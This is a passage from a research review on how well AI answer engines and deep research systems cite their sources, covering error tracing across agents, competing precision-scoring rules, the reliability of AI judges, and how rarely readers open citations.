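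Scores also seem to depend on the particular questions or runs. In the comparison of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than its score at any depth in this experiment.

### Information overload and other explanations

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in scores to information overload, meaning that models match facts to their sources less reliably as the number of sources grows. This is plausible, but other changes that come with deeper searching could also lower the scores.

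Chaganti found that cited claims were supported more often when the model received more text from each source. As the text from each source rose from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58% for retrieved papers and from 37% to 58% for the right ones. These figures leave out sentences without citations, which made up more than half of the briefs. The result is evidence against overload from longer extracts, but it doesn't rule out overload from a larger number of sources. Even 1,500 characters is very little text for a deep research system, and Chaganti cites an earlier study in which citations became worse when a model received full pages instead of selected snippets.

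Longer reports are another possible cause. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined a tool that writes reports on scientific literature and found that longer searches generally led to more citations. The same probably happened with GPT-5.4, whose percentages are consistent with a sample of 14 citations at 2 tool calls and around 120 citations at 150 tool calls. If the number of questions stayed the same, its reports must have contained several times as many citations at 150 calls. Length itself may matter, since Belem and colleagues found that points near the end of a summary were less accurate than earlier ones.

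The scoring could also lower the scores of longer reports even if the model made no more mistakes. Onweller and colleagues apply a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. One link after five sentences therefore becomes five citations, although it may apply only to the last sentence. The page would still be on the right topic for all five, so relevance would stay high while the fact check failed, which is the pattern in their results. They also judge each page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it can fail twice.

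The timing of the fall doesn't fit overload very well either. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 tool calls, when it had done little searching. Its later drop, from 37% at 100 calls to 17% at 150, looks more like overload. Claude lost less than one point over the same range, so any limit on how many sources a model can handle must differ greatly between models.

Results from other systems also make a general law unlikely. Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5 left far fewer statements unsupported in deep research mode than with ordinary search, even though it listed more sources. In ALCE, GPT-4's citations improved slightly when it received 20 passages instead of five. Overload may well explain part of what Onweller and colleagues measured, but an experiment would have to hold report length constant to show how much.

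### Tracing an unsupported sentence to its origin

Most deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A typical system has searchers that condense webpages, researchers that turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report. Several agents may rewrite a fact before it reaches the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone and present a way to find the agent that introduced each error.

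They begin with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks support from the pages it cites, taken together. A language model then compares the sentence with everything that the agent who wrote it had received:

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It removes the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*: the agent used information that it had no source for.
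3. It checks whether the sentence has any citation. If not, the error is an *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence as well. If these are not enough to support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.
5. If the sentence passes all these tests, the agent did its job correctly. The procedure then moves back to the agent that supplied the passages and starts again.

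The process ends when it finds an error or reaches an original webpage.

One example of an insufficient citation involves distributed support. A researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gave the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents the agent had read but not cited. In an example of an uncited output, a researcher's note linked to Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator repeated the content without the link.

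These two errors are much less serious than invention, because the system had a source and a better citation would have fixed the sentence. Even a hallucination in this sense isn't necessarily false. In one case the orchestrator added details about Japanese consumers that no other agent had given it, but the cited page did discuss some of them.

To check the method, people classified 50 sentences by hand. The automatic classification matched theirs in 76% of cases, so the shares of each type of error are approximate.

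### One document at a time, or several at once

Hirsch and colleagues applied these tests to three open systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these held the top three places among open systems on DeepResearch Bench. The researchers took 20 of its English tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each task. Agents that worked on one document made far fewer errors than those that combined several:

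| Task | System | Outputs with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one document | MS-Agent | 0.9 |
| Extract passages from one document | AI-Q | 3.8 |
| Extract passages from one document | MS-Agent | 6.4 |
| Summarise one document | TrajectoryKit | 14.9 |
| Summarise all documents returned for a query | AI-Q | 62.0 |
| Write research notes | MS-Agent | 46.6 |
| Write research notes | TrajectoryKit | 50.0 |
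| Write research notes | AI-Q | 70.8 |

AI-Q's search returns only three documents per query, so the jump to 62.0% doesn't require many sources. But the comparison also involves different models and systems. Tavily, an outside search service, writes AI-Q's summaries, while MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano and TrajectoryKit uses a small open model. The choice of model matters, since TrajectoryKit's error rate for single-document summaries is about 16 times MS-Agent's.

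Summarizing three documents is also harder than summarizing one because the summary has to cite the document each statement came from. Some of its errors may therefore be missing citations rather than false statements. In the fourth test, if a note cites two pages that each contain a fact and the next agent keeps only one of the links, the test discards the note and may record an error, even though the remaining page supports the fact.

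A comparison within MS-Agent addresses the objection about models. Its weakest model, GPT-5 nano, summarises single documents and made errors in 0.9% of sentences. The stronger GPT-5 mini writes chapters from many notes and made errors in 61.6%. A weaker model can't explain that difference, and missing citations can't explain most of it, because 78% of the chapter writer's errors were hallucinations. Chapters also differ from summaries in length and purpose, but this is some of the best evidence that combining sources is itself difficult for these systems.

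Hirsch and colleagues tested only running text and excluded table cells with citations, so their results don't apply to tables and don't help explain the low recall on table questions in the 2023 audit.

### Errors in the final report

Citation recall in the final reports was poor, at 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. The researcher agents accounted for 14.8% and the searcher agents for 0.4%.

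Attributing 84.7% of errors to the orchestrator seems at odds with the error rates for individual agents, since AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in 30.9% of its sentences and its researchers in 70.8%. One explanation is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything the researchers write. Another is that the procedure tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first error, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle a fact, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. In cases of uncited input reliance, for example, an earlier agent must have left out the citation. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors that the orchestrator made or failed to prevent, some of which had earlier causes.

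About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. The rest were citation errors, in which the system had the information but lost or omitted its source. The other two systems failed in different ways:

- In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of errors and the chapter writer for the rest. Some citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of webpages, which is a software fault that says little about how well the model combines sources.
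- In TrajectoryKit, every error began with the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a page that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model for every agent, which may be why invention was so much more common.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two simple changes to AI-Q separately, with 50 tasks. The first gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes, so that each piece of text came from one document. The second added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's prompt.

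| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Each change raised recall by about five points without making the reports noticeably worse. The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so the gains could be partly or wholly due to chance, although both changes also improved precision, which is some evidence that the gains are real. If the gain from the extracts is real, it suggests that combining documents in intermediate notes reduces support. The reduction would be modest, since the change removed only about one in seven of the unsupported statements. The orchestrator still had to combine the extracts.

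## How scoring rules treat statements with several citations

Some scoring rules require each cited page to support the whole sentence, which penalises an answer engine for combining pages, even correctly. Other rules give full credit for the same citations. The choice of rule mainly affects citation precision. Automatic judges and benchmark answer keys introduce further errors, but several of these errors raise the scores of combined answers.

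### Four ways to score precision

Suppose a sentence states two facts, A and B, and cites several pages. Researchers have used at least four rules to decide which citations count towards precision:

- Liu and colleagues, in the 2023 audit, count a citation if it supports the whole sentence. They also count one that supports part of it, provided that all the citations together support the whole and none does so alone.
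- Gao and colleagues, in ALCE, first require the citations to support the sentence together. They then count each citation unless it can't support the sentence alone and the others can do so without it.
- Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, count a citation if it supports the sentence alone. They also count it if it completes the support when added to some of the other citations that can't support the sentence by themselves.
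- Onweller and colleagues compare each citation with the whole sentence separately, and count it only if that page supports everything.

The table applies each rule to the sentence about A and B:

| What the cited pages support | Liu and colleagues | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | Each page alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1: A. Page 2: B | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Pages 1 and 2: A. Page 3: B | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
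| Page 1: A. Page 2: B. Page 3: both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Page 1: A. Page 2: B. Page 3: neither | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |

When a sentence makes claims A and B, and two cited pages support A while a third supports B, ALCE credits only the page about B. Either page about A could be removed without losing support for the sentence, so ALCE counts both as irrelevant, even though removing both would leave A without a source. This result conflicts with the aim of Gao and colleagues, who chose not to require a minimal set of citations because human writers often cite extra sources for credibility and readers may welcome them. Their rule does allow extra pages that each support the whole sentence, but not extra pages that support only part of it.

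Judging each page alone has a much larger effect. If a report has 100 sentences, of which 80 need one page and 20 need two, it scores only 67% even when it cites exactly the right pages. The other 40 of its 120 citations fail because each page supports only part of its sentence. This could explain part of the drop that Onweller and colleagues found as models searched more, but probably not all of it. For it to explain GPT-5.4's whole drop, with accuracy unchanged, nearly four-fifths of the model's links would have had to move into sentences that need several pages.

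DeepResearch Bench also judges one page at a time, after a language model breaks the report into separate statements. If the model splits a sentence into A with page 1 and B with page 2, both citations pass, but it can't split a claim derived from both pages this way.

*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, judges citations separately without this penalty. Its judge sorts each sentence's citations into supporting and non-supporting ones, and separately decides whether the citations support the whole sentence. The instructions are also lenient when the judge has only a paper's title. It should then accept the citation if the title suggests that the paper is relevant.

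Scoring rules may also shape future models. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, note that reinforcement learning increasingly relies on language models as judges. Training against a judge that reads one page at a time would tend to discourage sentences that need two pages to support them, even when they best answer the question.

### How much the choice of rule changes scores

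Qian and colleagues scored the same answers under ALCE's rule and their own. Among seven models prompted with two examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most:

| GPT-3.5 Turbo's citation precision | ALCE's rule (%) | Revised rule (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 51.9 | 67.6 | Fifth to first |
| ELI5 | 24.9 | 47.2 | Last to third |

The other six models gained between one and eight points on these two datasets. One explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo often cited several overlapping pages, which ALCE penalises.

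However, some other part of the calculation must also differ, perhaps how it averages over answers. Any citation that counts under ALCE's rule should also count under the revised one, so precision should never fall, but on a third dataset, WebGLM-QA, it fell by four to eight points for all six models that the researchers had trained for the task. The printed formula also omits the condition that the other citations can't support the sentence by themselves. If the researchers' code followed the formula, nearly every citation on a supported sentence would count, including useless ones.

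Qian and colleagues' version of citation recall leaves out any uncited statement that the retrieved passages don't support. They wanted to exempt common sense and phrases that introduce the next point, but the rule also exempts invented facts that have no citation. In practice, recall rose by only about one to three points for most models.

### Can automatic judges combine evidence?

All of these rules need a judge, usually a language model, to decide what a page or a group of pages supports. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested 25 automatic judges on examples that they built from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They took questions with known answers, extracted the facts behind each answer, and had ChatGPT rewrite those facts as cited text. Because they knew which facts each answer needed, they could also create three kinds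 of faulty evidence:

- For partial support, they deleted a necessary fact.
- For a contradiction, they replaced the answer with a different one of the same type.
- For irrelevant evidence, they substituted unrelated facts.

In one example of partial support, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage shows only that he stars in the film.

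The benchmark also sorts questions by how the evidence combines. In a union, each fact contributes part of the answer, as when two films share a title and the answer names both directors. In an intersection, the same answer must fit several facts, as when a question asks for an actor who appeared in one film and directed another. In a concatenation, the facts form a chain. For example, a writer born in Bonn was born in North Rhine-Westphalia because Bonn is in that state.

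The judges had to choose among full support, partial support, contradiction and irrelevance. The scores below are micro-F<sub>1</sub>, which equals the share of correct choices when a judge gives one label per example:

| Judge | Single (%) | Union (%) | Intersection (%) | Concatenation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 61.6 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 58.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 59.3 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
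| Llama-3.1 70B | 54.5 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Vicuna 13B, trained on the benchmark | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 84.7 |

The GPT models did much worse on questions that combine evidence than on those that rest on a single fact, while the two large open models did only slightly worse, if at all. But the comparison is flawed because the single-fact questions seem to have no examples of partial support, which Hu and colleagues created by deleting one of several facts. If so, partial support makes up about 37% of the combined questions in the test set. It was also one of the hardest categories for every untrained judge. GPT-4's F<sub>1</sub> was 0.456 on partial support, compared with 0.771 on full support. Some of the apparent difficulty of combining evidence may therefore come from failing to notice that a piece is missing.

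Language models used as judges often mistook partial support for full support. On 200 partially supported answers, human annotators found evidence for 58% of the individual facts, while GPT-4 accepted 84% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 93%. Shared keywords seem to mislead the models. Given a claim about a video game's soundtrack, they often accepted a passage about the game's designer because it mentioned the same game. This error favours combined answers, because an engine that cited only one of two necessary pages could get credit for the facts on both.

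Training on the benchmark raised most models' scores above 90%, but the improvement didn't transfer well. The trained Vicuna judge scored 0.38 on 215 hand-labelled answers from ALCE. On the 200 partially supported answers, it overcorrected and accepted only 18% of the facts.

Newer models do better on a related task. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a question, the retrieved pages and a cited answer. The judge checks in order, stopping at the first failure, whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, whether those sources are independent, and whether they conflict. It then assesses how the answer combines them. The researchers rewrote real answers so that each would fail a known check or pass them all.

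On these 1,160 examples, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash found the correct stopping point 86.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 76.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 59.6% at low effort to 50.1% at high effort. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model from 38.3% to 83.9%, but it remained weakest at deciding whether an answer had overstated or understated what its sources agreed on, which is one of the most important things to check in combined answers.

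The second check reverses the usual penalty by requiring at least two sources. An answer that cites one authoritative source fails, even if that source fully answers the question. A benchmark built this way would favour answers with several citations.

### What CiteEval changes

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that checking only whether a cited page supports a sentence is too narrow a test of a good citation. A physics textbook and the script of a science-fiction film might both explain inertia, and a support test would rate them equally. ALCE's precision rule gives no credit to a page that supports half of a sentence if the other half has no source, even when no better page was available.

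CiteEval makes three changes. The judge receives all the retrieved passages, so it can check whether the engine failed to cite a better source. The judge also suggests specific edits, such as adding missing evidence or removing a redundant link, and rates the citations from 1 to 5. CiteEval doesn't score statements that didn't come from the retrieved passages, such as a repetition of the user's question.

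To test this approach, Xu and colleagues had people rate 1,000 answers with citations. The table shows how closely automatic scores for whole answers correlated with those ratings:

| Automatic score | Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE precision | T5-XXL | 0.170 |
| ALCE recall | T5-XXL | 0.223 |
| Recall from LQAC, a later method | GPT-4o | 0.526 |
| CiteEval | GPT-4o | 0.668 |

ALCE's precision score had little relation to how people rated the citations. CiteEval's lead over LQAC recall is smaller than its lead over ALCE, so a stronger judge may account for much of the improvement over ALCE. The comparison also favored CiteEval because the raters followed its guidelines.

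The exclusions matter most for derived claims. For example, CiteEval classifies a calculation that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories as reasoning from earlier sentences, so it needs no citation. If an engine wrote "She has 35 Grammys, and three came with the group. Therefore she has 32 without it", CiteEval would probably exempt the second sentence. The engine would then not lose marks for failing to cite a page that states the number 32, but the score would no longer show whether the conclusion followed from the sources.

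CiteEval also exempts facts that a model adds from memory. No retrieved page could support them, but a reader can't check them either, and Liu and colleagues would have counted them as failures. Exemptions of this kind can hide large differences between models. LongCite-9B, a model trained to give citations, scored 0.564 when uncited statements that needed a source counted against it, and 0.843 when only cited statements counted. GPT-4o scored 0.898 and 0.949 under the same two rules.

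### Answer keys with only one source

Some benchmarks check citations against a list of correct pages or passages. This fails if the same fact also appears somewhere that isn't on the list. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and twice on page 34. The answer key lists only the chart, so a model that cites page 34 gets no credit.

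In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a necessary fact outside the answer key. In MMDocRAG, where a model chooses from 15 candidate passages and images, an unlisted candidate supplied a necessary fact in 28.1% of questions. These rates are probably too low, because Claude did the original annotation and two people who rechecked 60 questions found several copies it had missed. Correcting for this raises both rates to about a third.

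For questions with a copy on another page, the answer key understated by 13 to 24 points how often a search put a suitable page first. Across all questions, the difference was only three to five points.

Scoring rules can favour answers with many citations. Under the original scoring of 91 systems' answers, a model that cited every listed copy of a source did better than one that cited a single sufficient source. When Yuan and colleagues credited equivalent sources, the average F<sub>1</sub> rose from 0.533 to 0.601. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cited about five passages per question, fell from 9th to 19th. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th; the trained Qwen models had cited two or fewer passages per question. Among the 65 stronger systems, the correction reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs.

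This problem can't explain the low scores on combined answers in the 2023 audit or in ALCE, because neither checks citations against a list of correct sources. It could affect tests that do, such as those that require citations to specific table cells.

### Evidence cut short before judging

A judge that sees only the beginning of a source may miss the part that supports the claim. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, showed that this can badly distort a comparison between two systems. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 answered from passages retrieved from 24 research papers. In the other, it browsed a wiki it had compiled from the same papers. Cochran preregistered the main comparison but added the citation analysis later.

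As first run, the scoring script cut every cited passage to 1,500 characters. The retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from retrieval and none of the wiki's 241. With the full passages, the result reversed:

| Share of cited claims | Retrieval (%) | Wiki (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, passages cut short | 18.9 | 40.2 |
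| Supported, full passages | 53.8 | 41.5 |
| Unsupported, passages cut short | 34.1 | 6.2 |
| Unsupported, full passages | 12.1 | 7.1 |

The judge, GPT-5.4, changed its verdict on 57 of the 132 retrieval claims. When Cochran repeated the scoring with the cut still in place, only 19 verdicts changed, so random variation can't explain the reversal.

Even the corrected scores were too low. Two people checked 100 of the claims and agreed on 94. They found support for 78% of the retrieval claims and for 78% or 86% of the wiki's, depending on the annotator. The corrected judge's verdicts matched one annotator's on only 69 claims and the other's on 65. In every disagreement, the person accepted the claim and the judge did not, and most of these were claims that GPT-5.4 had rated only partly supported. The older judges that Hu and colleagues tested tended to accept claims that people rejected, so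 a correction that suits one judge may not suit another.

Cochran's 13 questions don't show whether shortened evidence hurts answers that combine sources more than answers that use one, but there is reason to expect it. If shortening removes the relevant passage from one page in five, independently for each page, a judge can still find support for 80% of sentences that need one page but only 64% of sentences that need two.

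### Two publications from one study

Two pages can both support a sentence without being independent evidence for it. A clinical trial often leads to a main report followed by papers on side effects or particular groups of patients. If an answer cites two papers from the same trial for the same finding, both citations can receive the maximum precision score, but a reader who sees two links may think that two trials reached the same result.

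Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models make this mistake when they judge evidence. For one claim, that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, they first gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

When asked directly which paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all 10 attempts for each of three medical claims. But when asked to assess the combined evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each claim. It recognised exact repeats every time.

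On two later claims, Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 study identifiers and told it to group papers by trial. Its errors fell from four out of five attempts to none on both claims, and it still credited separate trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time, even with the instruction. The results don't show how common the error is in practice, because the researchers chose a small set of claims to test for it and used identical inputs in the repeated attempts.

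Zhao and colleagues provide a rough estimate for one product, Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. They examined 256 of its answers, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that did not provide independent support, and another 32 failed to mention a conflict between sources.

Whether citing two papers from the same trial is an error depends on the statement. Two papers from the STRIVE trial can fully support "Erenumab reduces migraines", but not "Two trials found that erenumab reduces migraines". A judge that treats every paper as a separate study would accept both statements, making some combined answers look better supported than they are.

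### What human judges found

Scoring can't fully explain why combined answers appear less well supported, because people who read all the citations together also found weaker support for some of these answers. Among the questions in the 2023 audit with a known Wikipedia answer, citation recall was lowest for table questions without a short answer. The four precision rules don't affect that result, because recall depends on whether a statement's citations together fully support it.

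The human scores also have weaknesses. Marking whole sentences affects them, and people may overlook evidence when they have to search several long pages. The audit's figure for annotator agreement covers all statements, so it doesn't show whether annotators were less reliable on those with several citations.

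## Where citations are placed and what readers can check

The annotators in the 2023 audit opened the cited pages because it was their job, but ordinary readers can stop checking at any point, so the amount of work involved matters. It can differ a lot between two answers with the same facts and sources, depending on where the citation markers are placed and how much text each one points to.

### One answer in four layouts

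Suppose an engine has found the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films on three separate pages, A, B and C. It could put a marker after each fact:

> *The Fellowship of the Ring* runs for 178 minutes (A), *The Two Towers* for 179 (B) and *The Return of the King* for 201 (C).

It could group the markers at the end of the sentence:

> *The Fellowship of the Ring* runs for 178 minutes, *The Two Towers* for 179 and *The Return of the King* for 201 (A, B, C).

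It could write a short paragraph with a single marker that opens a list of all three pages:

> *The Fellowship of the Ring* runs for 178 minutes. *The Two Towers* runs for 179 minutes. *The Return of the King* runs for 201 minutes (Sources).

Or it could use a table with a source in each cell:

| Film | Running time in minutes |
|---|---|
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 178 (A) |
| *The Two Towers* | 179 (B) |
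| *The Return of the King* | 201 (C) |

A reader checks a fact by comparing it with a cited page. If each fact or cell has its own marker, there are three comparisons to make. If the markers are grouped, or the paragraph has only one, there are nine possible comparisons, because any of the three pages might support any of the three facts. A reader who stops once a page confirms a fact will need about six, but must try all three pages to be sure that a fact has no support. With ten facts from ten pages, there would be 100 possible comparisons instead of 10. Displaying page titles would remove most of the extra work, since each title here would name one film.

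Citation scores capture only part of this difference. The next table applies Liu and colleagues' rules to the four layouts, treating each row of the film table as a statement:

| Layout | Pairs to try | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker after each fact | 3 | 1 | 3/3 |
| Markers at the end of the sentence | 9 | 1 | 3/3 |
| One marker for the paragraph | 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Table with a source in each cell | 3 | 1 | 3/3 |

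The two single-sentence layouts get the same scores because the rules pool all the citations in a sentence. The paragraph scores badly because its first two sentences have no citations and two of the three pages cited in the last sentence don't support it.

Precise placement also gives the engine more chances to make mistakes. If it swapped A and B in the first layout, the first marker would lead readers to a page about the wrong film, although the score wouldn't change. Tables have a different weakness, which is that a heading can add a claim about every number. If the heading specified the cinema versions, the reader would have to check that claim on all three pages.

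Some statements have no single right place for a marker. The total of 558 minutes, for example, depends on all three pages, so its markers belong together. Readers could check it most easily if the answer showed the sum: 178 (A) + 179 (B) + 201 (C) = 558.

### How often models group their markers

Grouping citations at the end of a sentence seems to be common, although the best count comes from an unusual setting. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 20 questions about material that included video, audio and figures as well as text. The models had to cite timestamped stretches of picture or sound instead of webpages. Of the 600 sentences the models wrote, 89 had more than one citation, and 71 of those (80%) grouped the citations at the end. Two Gemini models wrote 79 of the 89, so the figure is weak evidence about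 other models.

Grouping citations would do less harm if every citation supported every fact in its sentence. In all 71 sentences, the annotators treated the whole group of citations as applying to each fact. But a citation can apply to a fact without being necessary for it. When the annotators marked which citations each fact strictly needed, between 49% and 67% passed, depending on the model, though these figures also cover sentences with one citation. In one example from the study, a sentence states two facts and cites both picture and sound, but one fact needs only the sound.

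The annotators' judgment may not apply to web answers. A video's images and audio often convey the same information at the same moment, so citations to the two overlap. Separate webpages are more likely to contain different facts.

Grouped markers can also hide a missing source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compares several ways of writing an answer from the same sources. In one example, the question is whether the directors of two films came from the same country. One version of the answer quotes four sources in four sentences, each with its own marker. A shorter version states that the Argentine Enrique Dawi directed one film and the British Reg Traviss the other, with three markers at the end. It leaves out the marker for the source that gives Dawi's nationality. The remaining quotation about him describes the film, not Dawi, as Argentine.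 If the engine had put a marker directly after "Argentine", a reader could have found the problem by opening one source.

### Page, passage or sentence

When a citation links to a whole page, readers have to find the relevant passage themselves. Linking to a single sentence avoids that search, but the sentence may be unclear on its own if it begins with "he" or depends on an earlier definition. Similarly, a table cell means little without its headings. According to Worledge and colleagues, in 2024 Perplexity and YouChat cited whole sources, while Gemini directed users to particular sentences.

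In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the cited unit affects citation quality. They gave four open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions about long documents. Each document was split into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited the numbers. The models always received the full document, so only the numbering changed. An AI judge scored precision as the share of cited units that contained relevant information, and recall by whether the cited units together supported the statement.

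The researchers then compared statements that cited similar amounts of text, so that large units would not win simply by including more. Across 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the smallest available unit was never the best. Units of four to eight sentences scored highest in 12 of them. The best size also depended on the task, as these F<sub>1</sub> scores for Llama 3.3 70B show. They cover statements that cited between 16 and 31 sentences:

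| Sentences per unit | HotpotQA | GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 0.602 | 0.826 |
| 8 | 0.565 | 0.879 |
| 16 | 0.459 | 0.901 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while GovReport tasks require summaries of long government reports. Wang and colleagues argue that a summary draws on long continuous passages, which large units keep whole. An answer that combines articles depends on facts that are far apart and a link between them. A unit of about four sentences can keep each fact with its immediate context and leave out the text in between.

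One example shows how a single sentence can be too small a unit to cite. The question is about the family of a man called Alberic III. One sentence names him, and the sentences after it give the relationship that the answer needs. With one-sentence units, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name, which doesn't support the answer. When all the sentences were in one unit, citing the same place produced a good citation.

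The size of the effect is less certain than these scores suggest. When Llama 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, its F<sub>1</sub> was 0.372 with one-sentence units and 0.667 with eight-sentence units. But it reached that range with a single eight-sentence unit, compared with about ten one-sentence units. Statements for which a model picks ten separate sentences are probably harder to support whatever the unit size, so the two groups of statements may not be comparable.

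The definition of precision also favours large units, because a whole unit counts if one sentence in it is relevant. Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, and that it fell at the largest size in 14 of the 16 combinations. This drop is good evidence against very large units, but it doesn't show how much of the low score for very small ones comes from the definition. Recall in the two largest models supports their view better, because it peaked with eight-sentence units for statements citing 16 to 31 sentences.

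In a further test, the researchers chose the best unit size for each dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half, without sorting statements by how much text they cited. F<sub>1</sub> was 16% to 30% higher than with one-sentence units, although some of this gain may have come from larger units citing more text. Unit size barely affected whether the answers were correct. At the size with the best citations, correctness differed from the one-sentence result by −2.3% to +4.4%.

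Small units may not even save readers time. For statements that cited between 8 and 15 sentences, models restricted to one-sentence units cited about nine of them, and the judge found only 30% to 39% relevant. A reader would have to check all these scattered sentences, most of them irrelevant. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check such citations. But while annotating 200 sampled statements, they often had to read beyond units of one or two sentences, and with units of 16 or more, the effort went into finding the relevant part. An engine might avoid both problems by citing a paragraph and highlighting the key sentence.

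### How long checking takes

Worledge and colleagues timed 31 annotators as they judged whether citations supported each sentence of an answer. To allow for differences in reading speed, they compared each person's times with that person's average for direct quotations. Reworded quotations took more than 40% longer to check. The slowest sentences to check took about three times as long as direct quotations. GPT-4 had written these sentences without sources, and a separate tool had added citations afterwards.

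The sentences that took longest to check also had the most citations, with an average of 3.14 per cited sentence compared with 1.19 for quotations. But Gemini's sentences, which never had more than one citation each, took longer to check than concise answers that averaged 1.90. Only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences were fully supported. Poor support may have slowed readers more than additional sources did, because a reader who doesn't find the evidence has to read everything before deciding that it isn't there.

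Quotations are quick to check partly because they don't combine facts from different sources, so readers must do that themselves. On questions that required facts from several sources, 40 of 153 quoted answers received less than the top rating for usefulness. Just over half of these 40 gave the facts without stating the conclusion.

The main comparison is between ways of writing, so it can't isolate the effect of an extra source. A better test would use sentences from one system that differ only in how many sources they need, and record how long readers take to check them and how often they judge them wrongly. Other timings come from trials of particular citation methods, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much less accurate readers become when support is spread over several pages.

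### How often people open citations

People rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. Participants clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to a page with an Overview. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links. They also collected the Overviews in April, and some of the sources could have changed by then. Many everyday searches don't call for checking, so readers aren't necessarily wrong to skip the sources.

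People don't check sources much even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, with instructions that didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources.

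Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could check six answers however they liked. Using sources outside the chatbot, 82 people checked all six answers and 63 checked none, the two most common patterns. Using links the chatbot supplied, the most common number of answers checked was zero. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), despite their expertise, checked citations selectively because they lacked time, and some found it hard to judge sources outside their own field.

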